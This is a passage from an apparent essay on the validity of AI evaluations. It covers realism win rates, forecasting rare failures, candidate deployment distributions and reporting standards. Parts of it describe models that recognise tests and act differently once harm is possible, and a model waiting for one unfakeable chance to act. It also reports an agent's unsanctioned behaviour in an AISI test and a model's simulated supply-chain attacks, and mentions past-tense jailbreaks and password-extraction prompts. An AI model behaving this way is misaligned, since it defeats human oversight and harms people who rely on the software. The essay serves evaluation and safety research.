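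The agreement between these figures means little, however. EvalDetectBench mostly contains benchmark questions, while Ahlqvist and colleagues used long simulated scenarios. The two studies also used different reference traffic, and judging two transcripts side by side is a different task from scoring each alone. Two tests could easily differ in realism and still get similar figures because one was compared with an easier reference.

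The model that produced a deployment transcript also affects how real it looks. Li and colleagues had six models each judge real coding sessions that had used each of the six. Every judge rated the Claude Opus 4.5 sessions the most deployment-like. The writing model explained 11.25% of the variance in suspicion scores, and the mix of writing models in the pool could change how the judges ranked on awareness. If a company replaced a pool of GPT sessions with a pool of Opus 4.5 sessions, its unchanged tests would probably become easier to detect.

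Regenerating replies, as OpenAI does, did not remove this effect. After the judge rewrote up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, the original model still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variance. OpenAI avoided this problem in its awareness experiment by running GPT-5.2 on conversations with GPT-5.2. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the new model might detect the difference.

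Users' tasks had a smaller effect, in the opposite direction. When each judge wrote its own reply to only the first user message, the requests from Opus 4.5's users looked the most like tests. Li and colleagues recommend taking real transcripts from the same model family as the judge. Souly and colleagues came close to this by asking only Claude models to tell tests from real sessions.

Real sessions can have a realism win rate below 50%, so 50% may be too high a target for audits. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut coding sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection, partway through and had an AI auditor continue them. A judge compared the results with 30 other real sessions from the same collection. The continued sessions won 42% of the time, the untouched originals 43%, and audits that the auditor invented from scratch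 29%.

The invented audits scored 29%, which is 21 points below 50% but 14 points below the 43% that genuine sessions scored. The starting session accounted for 92% of the variation in the audits' win rates, far more than the model or the scenario. Because there were only ten starting sessions, the 43% could change a good deal in another sample. Evaluators should report how genuine sessions score against their reference traffic, since an audit has to match that score.

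### Results reported separately by deployment source

Ahlqvist and colleagues report some win rates separately for WildChat and Claude Code. Neither set is a random sample of its product's traffic. The WildChat conversations come from *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026). Ten involve misuse, and ten involve someone in an unusual or vulnerable situation. The Claude Code sessions are a random draw, after some filtering, from about 3,000 that four research fellows donated.

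Ahlqvist and colleagues report separate figures for each source when testing DISH, a technique that runs the audited model inside the software of a real coding product, so that it sees the product's own instructions and tools. Because this text alone might fool a judge, they also compared transcripts with it removed. For most models, DISH still made audits look more realistic against both sources. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the improvement almost disappeared overall, and the separate figures reveal that DISH audits did worse than ordinary ones against WildChat. The original improvement was only from 1% to 3% and was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence of a reversal.

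A second experiment kept the same real sessions but changed how they were paired with audits. The team took the opening request from each of 50 Claude Code sessions and had an auditor simulate the rest. DISH raised the win rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 when the judge compared each simulation with the real session for the same task, but lowered it when the judge compared each simulation with all 50 real sessions. In the second case, the rate fell from 46.9% to 44.4% for Haiku and from 31.3% to 25.9% for Sonnet. The same-task results use only 100 judgements per model, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

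Comparing an evaluation with deployment traffic on the same task shows whether the environment is convincing, while comparing it with traffic on any task also reflects how typical the request is.

Win rates may measure more than one quality. In tests with Claude Opus 4.7, ordinary audits beat matching real sessions 15.8% of the time and DISH audits 13.6%. Yet when the judge compared the two kinds of audit directly, it preferred the DISH version 59.2% of the time. Anyone claiming that one audit is "more realistic" than another therefore needs to say what the judge compared them with.

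More realism doesn't always change the behaviour under test. In audits of whether models cheat on coding tasks, Kissane and colleagues gave an auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. This raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly. An evaluator who cares mainly about the cheating rate should check directly whether it depends on the reference, because a change in the win rate doesn't show whether the cheating rate has changed too.

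### Comparisons nobody has made

The comparison between OpenAI's recent traffic and WildChat is the clearest evidence that forecasts of misbehaviour rates are less accurate when the reference traffic is less representative. It covers only chat with one company's models. Nobody has shown how inaccurate a forecast from ChatGPT traffic would be for business customers, or how well public coding sessions would predict an agent's behaviour in use. Williams and colleagues ask other AI companies to test how well public data predict the behaviour of their own models. Only the companies can do this, because they hold the production traffic.

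None of these studies uses the same tests and judge to measure evaluation awareness separately against ChatGPT traffic, the institute's coding sessions and EvalDetectBench's pool. Ahlqvist and colleagues come closest, but they use two small samples and report separate results for each only for coding audits.

Several teams could use data they already have to report a separate result for each type of reference traffic. Sonnet 4.6's 10% win rate comes from equal numbers of WildChat and Claude Code transcripts, so it could mean 10% against each, or 20% against one and zero against the other. EvalDetectBench likewise gives one AUROC for a pool that is 56% chat and 44% agent sessions. Win rates are linear in the reference distribution, just as failure rates are, and so is an AUROC when the tests and the scoring stay fixed. With separate figures, a company could therefore recalculate the result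 for its own mix of chat and coding, and work out the tipping share for a claim that one model is better than another at spotting tests.

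## Rare failures and hostile use that every candidate may miss

ChatGPT logs, WildChat and the UK AI Security Institute's coding sessions all record what people have already done with a model. An evaluator can build several candidate distributions from such records, find that a conclusion holds under all of them, and still have no evidence about situations missing from all of them.

Suppose a company plans to let its workplace assistant pay suppliers' invoices. Until now the assistant could read an invoice and draft a payment, but an employee had to send the money. The new model sends 2% of payments to the wrong account, usually because someone has altered the bank details. This failure can't occur in consumer chats, developer requests or last year's workplace tasks, because no past user could let the assistant send money. The company tests 10,000 cases from each of these three candidate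 distributions and finds no wrong payments. After release, customers give the assistant a million tasks a month, and 0.5% of them include a payment, so the assistant makes 5,000 payments a month and sends 100 of them to the wrong account.

As with the untested spreadsheet requests, the company has to allow for a failure rate on payments anywhere from 0 to 100%. If payments make up 0.5% of tasks and nothing else fails, the company can say fewer than 1% of tasks will fail, but not fewer than 0.1%. Even the 1% claim depends on knowing how common payments will be, which is hard to forecast for a permission nobody has used.

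*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, points out that familiar-looking inputs don't guarantee familiar conditions. An invoice looks the same whether the assistant is summarising or paying it, but a wrong account number costs money only in the second case. The analysis adds that a difference between testing and deployment does not by itself show that a system will fail. The candidates would have given the same results even if the assistant had handled payments perfectly.

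### How far benchmarks are from real attacks

Records of ordinary use also tend to leave out attackers. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use excluded banned accounts, and the open copy of WildChat lacks conversations flagged as toxic. Evaluators often fill this gap with benchmarks of harmful requests, such as AdvBench and HarmBench.

Kaur found that prompts within each of these two benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to ordinary chatbot queries. A second measure, which compares meaning rather than wording, gave a similar ratio. The two benchmarks were about as different from each other as from ordinary traffic, so together they don't determine a deployment distribution.

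The comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, which should look different from ordinary conversation anyway. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one. Kaur thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

Kaur also proposes that evaluators report a test's distance to each component of deployment separately, including ordinary use, requests that resemble misuse, deliberate attacks, and versions of these in other languages, in code or as role play. For most evaluations today, they would have to report the distance to deliberate attacks as unknown. Even a short distance would not rule out failures under attack, because attackers have got past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, which barely changes the text.

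### Sample sizes for rare failures

A candidate distribution can include a dangerous kind of case and still yield too few examples. Kaur calculates how many independent prompts a test needs before a result of zero failures means much:

| What zero failures should achieve | Failure rate of 1 in 100 | Failure rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% chance that a model with this rate passes | 299 | 29,956 |
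| Double the odds that the rate is only half as high | 138 | 13,862 |
| Raise those odds tenfold | 458 | 46,049 |
| Raise those odds a hundredfold | 915 | 92,097 |

The first row gives the smallest n for which (1 − p)ⁿ is below 0.05, where p is the failure rate. AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough for three of the four standards at a failure rate of 1 in 100. At 1 in 10,000, a model would complete AdvBench without a failure about 95% of the time. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

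Real benchmarks need more prompts than the table shows, because they often contain many variants of one template and a model tends to treat the variants alike. With ten variants per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the required number of prompts rises by a factor of roughly 1.9, from 299 to about 570 and from 29,956 to about 57,000. A run with no failures bounds the failure rate only for the distribution that supplied the prompts, so 57,000 consumer chats would leave the failure rate under attack unknown.

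### Forecasting from the highest failure probabilities

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn from tests in which nothing goes wrong. A model's replies vary between attempts, so a request it refuses once might succeed on the thousandth try. The paper defines a query's *elicitation probability*, p, as the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. An evaluator can estimate p by sampling many replies or, when the behaviour is a specific text, calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

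The method converts each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and ranks the queries by score. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is roughly linear in ψ. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to the number of queries in the deployment.

In an invented test of 1,000 queries, suppose that the tenth-highest query has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the highest has 1%. These represent the top 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 1,000. On a straight line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor, here two thirds, each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

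| Query | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% (measured) |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% (forecast) |

Among 100,000 queries, the evaluator should expect one that works about one time in eight, even though no query in the test worked more than one time in a hundred.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

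The method assumes that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because another model wrote both sets from the same instruction. Jones and colleagues did not study shifts in distribution between the two sets, but they note that attackers may adapt to a model and users may use it in new settings. They hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk.

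An evaluator can run the forecast separately for each candidate distribution. If at most 1 in 100,000 queries exceeds a given probability under each candidate, the same is true of any mixture of them. However far the evaluator extrapolated, the forecast for the payment assistant would still not cover payments.

### When these forecasts come out too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, break the forecast's error into parts:

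forecast − actual highest score = T + C − G + remainder

T comes from fitting a line to a few top scores, and in most practical set-ups it makes the forecast too high, which is the safer direction. C depends on whether the line is really straight. If extreme scores are more common than a straight line implies, C is negative and lowers the forecast. G appears when a rare, high-risk type of input is missing from the test but present in deployment, and it always lowers the forecast.

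They built such a case with a language model that had a secret password and was told never to reveal it. Most prompts were moderately good attempts to extract the password, but 0.32% were much stronger ones written by an optimisation program. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of the strong ones, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. When the test contains none, the forecast extrapolates a line from the moderately good prompts alone, which are the wrong kind.

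A further error arises when the test and deployment distributions differ. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the gap between the extremes of two distributions can be arbitrarily large in a big enough deployment, however close the distributions are by two standard measures of overall difference. Two candidates can therefore have nearly the same average failure rate but very different worst cases. In the password experiment, taking the test prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others raised the squared forecast error from 3.08 to 13.83.

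Forecasts can be too low even when nobody has planted a rare kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a reply to a toxic prompt from WildChat would begin with a word from a blocklist. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The difference from the 34% in Jones and colleagues' experiments may be due to the prompts, since real toxic messages vary much more than queries written from one instruction.

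The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model until its failures follow the line. This cut the squared error in the password experiment by a factor of about 60. It worked almost as well with the mild test prompts, but only because the training included samples from the deployment distribution, so it can't correct for a situation that nobody has sampled.

### Situations too dangerous to test

Some situations are missing from every candidate because a realistic test of them could do real damage. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a general argument from this:

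1. A test of an untrusted model must limit the harm the model can do.
2. A useful deployment must let the model affect the world, and so leaves it able to do some harm.
3. Every safe test therefore differs from deployment in at least this respect.
4. If the model can detect the difference, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about what it will do when harm is possible.

The model doesn't have to detect the difference every time. It would be enough to recognise a few real opportunities to do damage.

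The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published an incident report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during a routine cybersecurity test. On 1 October 2026, it described security changes it had made to its evaluations. Tighter restrictions make such tests safer, but they may also make the test environment look less like an ordinary company network.

The argument has much less force for a chat assistant that only writes text. An evaluator can give it a real user's message without showing anyone the reply, and the model receives exactly the same input as it would in use. The argument matters most for agents, which can check whether a payment went through or a server exists. Even for agents, it mainly weakens good results, and a safe test can still reveal a problem. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people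 rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A bad result like this is worth acting on, even if the model might have been more careful with real software.

Readers of the post suggested ways around the problem. One was to start from real sessions with an earlier model and fake the results of the new model's actions, much as Williams and colleagues do in OpenAI's deployment simulation. But people may use the new model in ways they never used the earlier one. Another suggestion was to build two tests, disguise one as deployment, and compare the model's behaviour in each. Both would still be safe, so a capable model could correctly recognise both as tests.

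A third reader proposed a series of tests ranging from obviously artificial to highly realistic. If the model stops recognising them as tests at some point, it presumably can't recognise more realistic ones either. The reader also raised the main objection, that a sufficiently capable model could pretend to stop noticing.

*Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* offers a partial answer, which is to replace the untrusted model with trusted human experts. The experts can safely explore both a copy of the test and a setting with real internet access and real computing jobs. If they can't tell the two apart with AI help, a model of about human-expert ability probably can't either. According to the post, this would be expensive and would not work for models well above human level, and people might not explore as effectively as a model that can infer a great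 deal from small details of a text.

A harder objection, from one commenter, is that a model might have a billion chances to act in deployment and needs only one that is too complex for anyone to have faked. No practical number of tests can establish how convincing the most convincing of those real situations will be. This seems to be a real limit on what testing alone can prove, though it applies only to a model that is waiting for such a chance. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the wider problem, lists two other approaches that change the model instead of the test: keeping information about evaluations out of its training, and suppressing its awareness of being tested.

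### Adding what the candidates lack

An evaluator can reduce the gap by adding a hostile candidate, in which skilled people or automated attackers try to make the model fail and adapt to its replies. Its result should stay separate from the average, which can hide successful attacks. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is an attack and 5% of attacks succeed. Attacks then add only 0.0005 percentage points to the overall failure rate, but 10 million daily requests would include 50 successful attacks.

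Kaur's method measures how strongly an unsuccessful attack suggests that a model is acceptable. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones. If a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against models that have the problem and 10% of the time against acceptable ones, a single failed campaign raises the odds that the model is acceptable ninefold. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to provide the same evidence. If the campaign instead succeeds 85% of the time against acceptable models, its failure raises the odds only 1.5-fold. To know these percentages, the evaluator has to try the campaign on a model known to have the problem, and companies almost never publish the result.

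If a hidden trigger is arbitrary, like a secret password, a clever search strategy doesn't help an attacker find it. Srivastava proves that when the trigger covers a randomly chosen fraction ε of inputs, m queries find it with probability at most mε, whatever strategy the attacker uses. If the trigger covers one input in a million, 10,000 queries have at most a 1% chance of finding it.

For rare kinds of input that the evaluator can name, *stratified sampling* is more efficient than random sampling. The evaluator draws a fixed number of cases of each kind and weights the results by each kind's real share. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 concerns self-harm, and the model fails on 5% of those. A random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about ten self-harm requests and, more likely than not, no failures on them. If the evaluator instead takes 5,000 requests about self-harm and 5,000 others,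 the first group will contain about 250 failures. Self-harm requests therefore contribute 0.001 × 5%, or 0.005%, to the overall failure rate, with a standard error of only about 0.0003 percentage points. But if the other 5,000 requests produce no failures, their true failure rate could still be as high as 0.06%, twelve times that contribution.

Schwarzer and Niekum identify two limits of such methods. The sample has to cover every region where failures occur, which generally requires the knowledge the test is supposed to provide. These methods also cause many failures by design, which may be unacceptable if failures during testing do real damage.

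The evaluator should list the situations that remain uncovered. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* recommends that evaluators report the exact configuration they tested and state which claims about deployment the evidence supports. For the workplace assistant, the list might look like this:

| Uncovered situation | Why every candidate lacks it | What the company can do |
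|---|---|---|
| Paying invoices | No past user had the permission | Test with a simulated bank, then require human approval at first |
| Emails written to trick the assistant | Past logs contain few attacks | Add a hostile candidate |
| Failures rarer than 1 in 10,000 tasks | The samples are too small | Rely on other evidence and monitor use |
| Real access to a customer's main servers | A realistic test could do damage | Withhold the access |

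Such a list can include only situations someone has thought of. After release, the company can still record how often each one occurs and keep requiring human approval until it has enough real cases to measure the failure rate.

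## Reporting which conclusions survive

To judge a conclusion, readers need the exact claim, every candidate distribution with the reason for including it, the result under each, and a list of situations that weren't covered. With a handful of candidates, this fits on a page or two.

### A completed report for models A and B

Suppose the company choosing between models A and B registered three claims before testing: A fails on fewer than 1.5% of responses, B does too, and A fails less often than B. It then graded 10,000 new conversations per model in each context. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

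| Candidate | Why it is defensible | A fails | B fails | A minus B (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Most people meet the model here | 0.335% (0.22 to 0.45) | 0.52% (0.38 to 0.66) | −0.185 (−0.366 to −0.004) |
| Developer use | Other firms' products will depend on it | 1.31% (1.09 to 1.53) | 0.82% (0.64 to 1.00) | +0.490 (+0.206 to +0.774) |
| Workplace use | Firms act on its answers | 0.695% (0.53 to 0.86) | 0.64% (0.48 to 0.80) | +0.055 (−0.171 to +0.281) |

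The company next gives a verdict on each claim:

| Claim | Consumer chat | Developer use | Workplace use | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B fails on under 1.5% | Holds | Holds | Holds | Survives |
| A fails on under 1.5% | Holds | Undecided | Holds | Survives only in consumer chat and workplace use |
| A fails less often than B | Holds | Does not hold | Undecided | Reverses |

Undecided results need a label separate from pass and fail. Calling A's developer result a pass would overstate the evidence, because the interval extends to 1.53%, and calling it a failure would suggest that the company had found a problem.

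Below the tables, the company gives the tipping share. B becomes the better model once developers make up about 27% of combined consumer and developer traffic, though the data can't separate the two models at any developer share between about 1% and 53%.

The last entry lists what no candidate distribution covers: deliberate attacks, a planned feature for paying invoices, and products with a larger share of coding than developer use.

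The three verdicts lead to three kinds of statement:

- *Survives.* "Model B fails on fewer than 1.5% of responses in consumer chat, developer use and workplace use, and in any mixture of the three. Its highest estimated rate is 0.82%, in developer use."
- *Survives only in named contexts.* "Model A fails on fewer than 1.5% of responses in consumer chat and workplace use. In developer use its estimated rate is 1.31%, but the true rate could be slightly above 1.5%."
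- *Reverses.* "Model A fails less often than B in consumer chat (0.335% against 0.52%) and more often in developer use (1.31% against 0.82%). The workplace result is too close to call."

Each statement should also name the situations it does not cover, because readers often quote a statement without the table beneath it. The company should avoid writing that A "was safer in one context out of three", because that wording implies the contexts are equally important when one of them might account for 90% of traffic.

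### Reading a specification curve

With dozens of candidate distributions, a table becomes hard to read and a *specification curve* works better. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson introduced this type of graph in a 2020 paper. A specification is one complete set of choices, so each candidate distribution counts as one. *Making Uncertainty Visible* summarises their method in three steps: identify a set of justified, valid and non-redundant specifications, plot the results to show which choices matter, and run a statistical test across all the specifications together.

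The graph's upper panel shows the estimates from lowest to highest, each with its interval. The lower panel has a row for every option, such as "weighted by user" or "weighted by message", with a mark under each estimate that used it. A reader first finds where the estimates cross the value that would change the conclusion, which is zero when comparing two models. The marks below then show what the estimates on each side have in common. If nearly all the "weighted by message" marks are on one side, the conclusion probably depends on the unit of counting. If they are spread evenly, the unit hardly matters.

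*Making Uncertainty Visible* applied multiverse analysis to a study that had found more news coverage of China in countries that trade more with it. Varying six choices, including the search terms and the statistical model, gave 144 combinations. All 144 estimates were positive, but some of the intervals included zero, so those estimates were too imprecise to establish the direction on their own.

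A researcher can use the joint test to check whether chance could produce the whole pattern. This involves repeatedly shuffling the data to remove any real effect, recalculating the curve each time, and counting how often a shuffled curve is as one-sided as the real one. Passing this test is a weaker result than surviving, because A could do better than B in most specifications, more often than chance would explain, and still do worse in the one that a particular customer cares about.

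A plain table is better than a curve for three to six candidates, because it has room for each candidate's name, exact figures and justification. A curve becomes worthwhile when the evaluator combines several choices. For example, four products, three periods and four units of counting give 48 specifications.

### Splitting the variation by source

A long list of results is more useful if readers can tell which choice caused the differences. Crainic, Yee and Koh did this in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* (2026) for studies that use language models in place of human survey respondents. They built 2,592 combinations across six models, varying the persona, question framing, style of the system instructions, temperature and number of worked examples. They ran 600 specifications on three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters.

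η² measures each choice's influence as the share of the total variance in the results that the choice accounts for. On gun control, the framing of the question accounted for 16.0% of the variance and the choice of model for 6.5%. On the other two topics, the choice of model mattered most. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the most influential choice on one topic is also the most influential on another.

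The difference between the parties had the expected direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of specifications on the three questions, but its size was much less trustworthy. On the well-posed questions, the gap between the simulated parties was 1.71 to 2.17 times the gap in the real survey. Agreement among specifications could not reveal this error. Crainic and colleagues found it only by comparing the results with human answers.

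The same calculation on the six failure rates of models A and B attributes 75% of the variance to the context, 4% to the model and 21% to the combination of the two. Failure rates therefore depend heavily on where people use the models, but only the combination can reverse the ranking, because without it the gap between A and B would be the same in every context. These shares also depend on which candidate distributions the evaluator includes, and three similar contexts would make the influence of context look small.

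### How evaluation choices changed a fairness score

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, measured how much an evaluator could gain by reporting selectively. They trained 61,440 models to predict which low-income Americans under 65 have public health insurance. They scored fairness by comparing racial groups on two rates: how often the model correctly predicts coverage for people who have it, and how often it wrongly predicts coverage for people who don't. The score is the larger of the two gaps between groups, so 0 means perfectly fair and 1 means completely unfair.

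They then evaluated every model in 28 ways without changing the model or its predictions. The evaluator could compare all racial groups separately or compare the white majority with everyone else, keep or drop certain groups, and use all the test data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles only or US citizens only. Choosing a subset sets the reference distribution, while changing how people are grouped changes the measure itself.

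Simson and colleagues found that the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.9 for 94.51% of the models. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 when they used all the data and compared every group, but a perfect 0 under another evaluation. They call picking the favourable evaluation "fairness hacking".

The 94.51% shows how much room a dishonest evaluator would have. Honest evaluators would probably disagree by less, because Simson and colleagues included practices that they strongly discourage, such as dropping small racial groups. Some of the variation may be noise, because the score uses the largest gap between any two groups, and the smallest group made up only about 0.01% of the data, so a few people could change the score a lot. The study also covers only one prediction task.

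### Rules against selective reporting

The company comparing A and B could exploit the same freedom by publishing only the consumer result. Registering the claims and candidates beforehand makes that omission visible and also guards against lucky results. If A and B were equally safe and the company tested them on ten independent candidates, there would be about a 22% chance that at least one showed a statistically significant lead for A. A reader who saw only that candidate would not know about the other nine.

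Researchers also have to register how they select the candidates. *Making Uncertainty Visible* recommends testing a small set of the most important combinations when a full analysis would take too many resources, but notes that deciding which ones are important gives researchers another chance to steer the result. A company could also test privately and then register only the candidates that gave favorable results. An outside evaluator who chooses and draws the samples would make that much harder.

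The company should then publish every result. Simson and colleagues recommend releasing the complete analysis alongside the system, and warn against using the analysis to search for the evaluation with the best score. They note that evaluating one fixed model in many ways takes little computing power, so expense is seldom a good reason to skip an analysis when the model's outputs already exist. Testing new contexts is more expensive when it requires new conversations and expert grading, and the company should say which contexts it left out for that reason.

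If a press release or product page has room for only one main figure, the company should decide in advance which candidate distribution it will come from and say why, for instance because consumer chat has the most users. It should also put the least favourable result next to it: "Model A fails on 0.335% of responses in consumer chat and 1.31% in developer use." This adds only a few words and keeps readers from assuming that the lower rate applies everywhere.

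### The objection that several results give no answer

A manager deciding which model to buy may prefer a single score to a table of "holds", "does not hold" and "undecided", because the score at least allows a decision.

Most buyers, however, use a model in only one or two contexts, so a narrower claim is more useful to them. A firm that runs a consumer chatbot should choose A, and one that builds developer tools should choose B. If the chatbot firm relied on an overall score that favoured B, it would pick the worse model for its users.

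Narrowing the claim does not help a company that must use one model for everyone. The company still has to compare its traffic forecast with the tipping share or decide how much weight to give the worst case. If the forecast is too vague for that comparison, the evaluation hasn't settled the choice, and a single score would have hidden this.

Narrowing a claim can also become selective reporting. If the evaluator keeps dividing the data, almost any model will beat the others on some subset, perhaps consumers' weekend requests for advice. The company should narrow a claim only to contexts that it defined before testing. A promising result in a smaller group is a reason to run a new test on that group.

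### Claims that name the model, scaffold and context

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* proposes a general way to state such limits. It writes a deployed system's behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the scaffold (instructions, memory, tools and interface), and C is the context (the users, the kind of task and the human oversight). Evidence about M alone can't establish B unless S and C are fixed or don't matter.

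The paper illustrates this with two medical systems built on the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The other asks about the patient's history, medicines and allergies, and gives no recommendation until it has the answers. Testing the model alone would not reveal how differently the two systems can behave.

The paper therefore recommends that claims about alignment match the level of the evidence, whether that is the model, its individual responses, its interactions with users, or the whole deployment. It proposes replacing a single score with an "alignment profile" that includes model-level results, interaction results, evidence on how these change with the scaffold, and a statement of which deployed configurations the evidence supports.

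A claim in this form might read, "Model A, with the company's standard instructions and web search, fails on fewer than 1.5% of replies to adults in consumer chat." The claim should also give the period and the unit of counting, since either can change the rate.

The paper considers the objection that such specific claims would make it impossible to compare results from different companies. It replies that current practice often puts comparability ahead of validity, and it suggests testing every model with the same fixed scaffolds. With a candidate set, companies could also keep results comparable by agreeing on one shared distribution, reporting its results in the first row of the table, and putting their own contexts below it.

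### What official guidance asks for

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks. Developers may show that they comply with the AI Act by following the code or in another way. The European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

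Under the code, evaluations should have "external validity", meaning that their results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A developer may show this by documenting the test environment, how varied it is, and how it differs from the real-world context. The code also has a rule on elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that elicitation must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and how the model is expected to be used.

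Under these provisions, developers should describe the gap between the test and real use, but they need not calculate whether a conclusion would change under another description of use. The code comes closest to this when it suggests repeating evaluations under different conditions and environments, but it lists this as one way to show that results are accurate within the test setting.

In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on benchmark testing. The draft covers setting objectives, running benchmarks and reporting results, and includes a practice on making qualified claims. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports that practice and asks for more detail. It recommends stating with each claim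 whether a person will check the system's work, because an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist someone but not to act alone.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the EU, builds on the NIST draft in *Best Practice* (July 2026). The guide tells outside evaluators to state what a test covers and excludes, and to make it reflect actual use as far as practical. For a customer-facing product, for example, the format of the prompts and the difficulty of the tasks should resemble what customers send. The guide mostly concerns tests of ability. It doesn't cover how to interpret results or how to test a model's behavioral tendencies, so it gives no direct guidance on a claim like "A fails less often than B".

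The most specific request is in a July 2026 NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). It provides a template with a field called "Intended Use Evaluated", which states the task or application that a group of results was meant to assess. Another, optional field covers performance under changed distributions and under attack.

In the template's default version, a developer must fill in "Intended Use Evaluated" only when documenting evaluations separately for more than one task or application. A company could therefore leave the field blank by pooling consumer chat, developer use and workplace use into one score, but would have to label each use if it reported them separately. Requiring the field for every score would remove this advantage of pooling.
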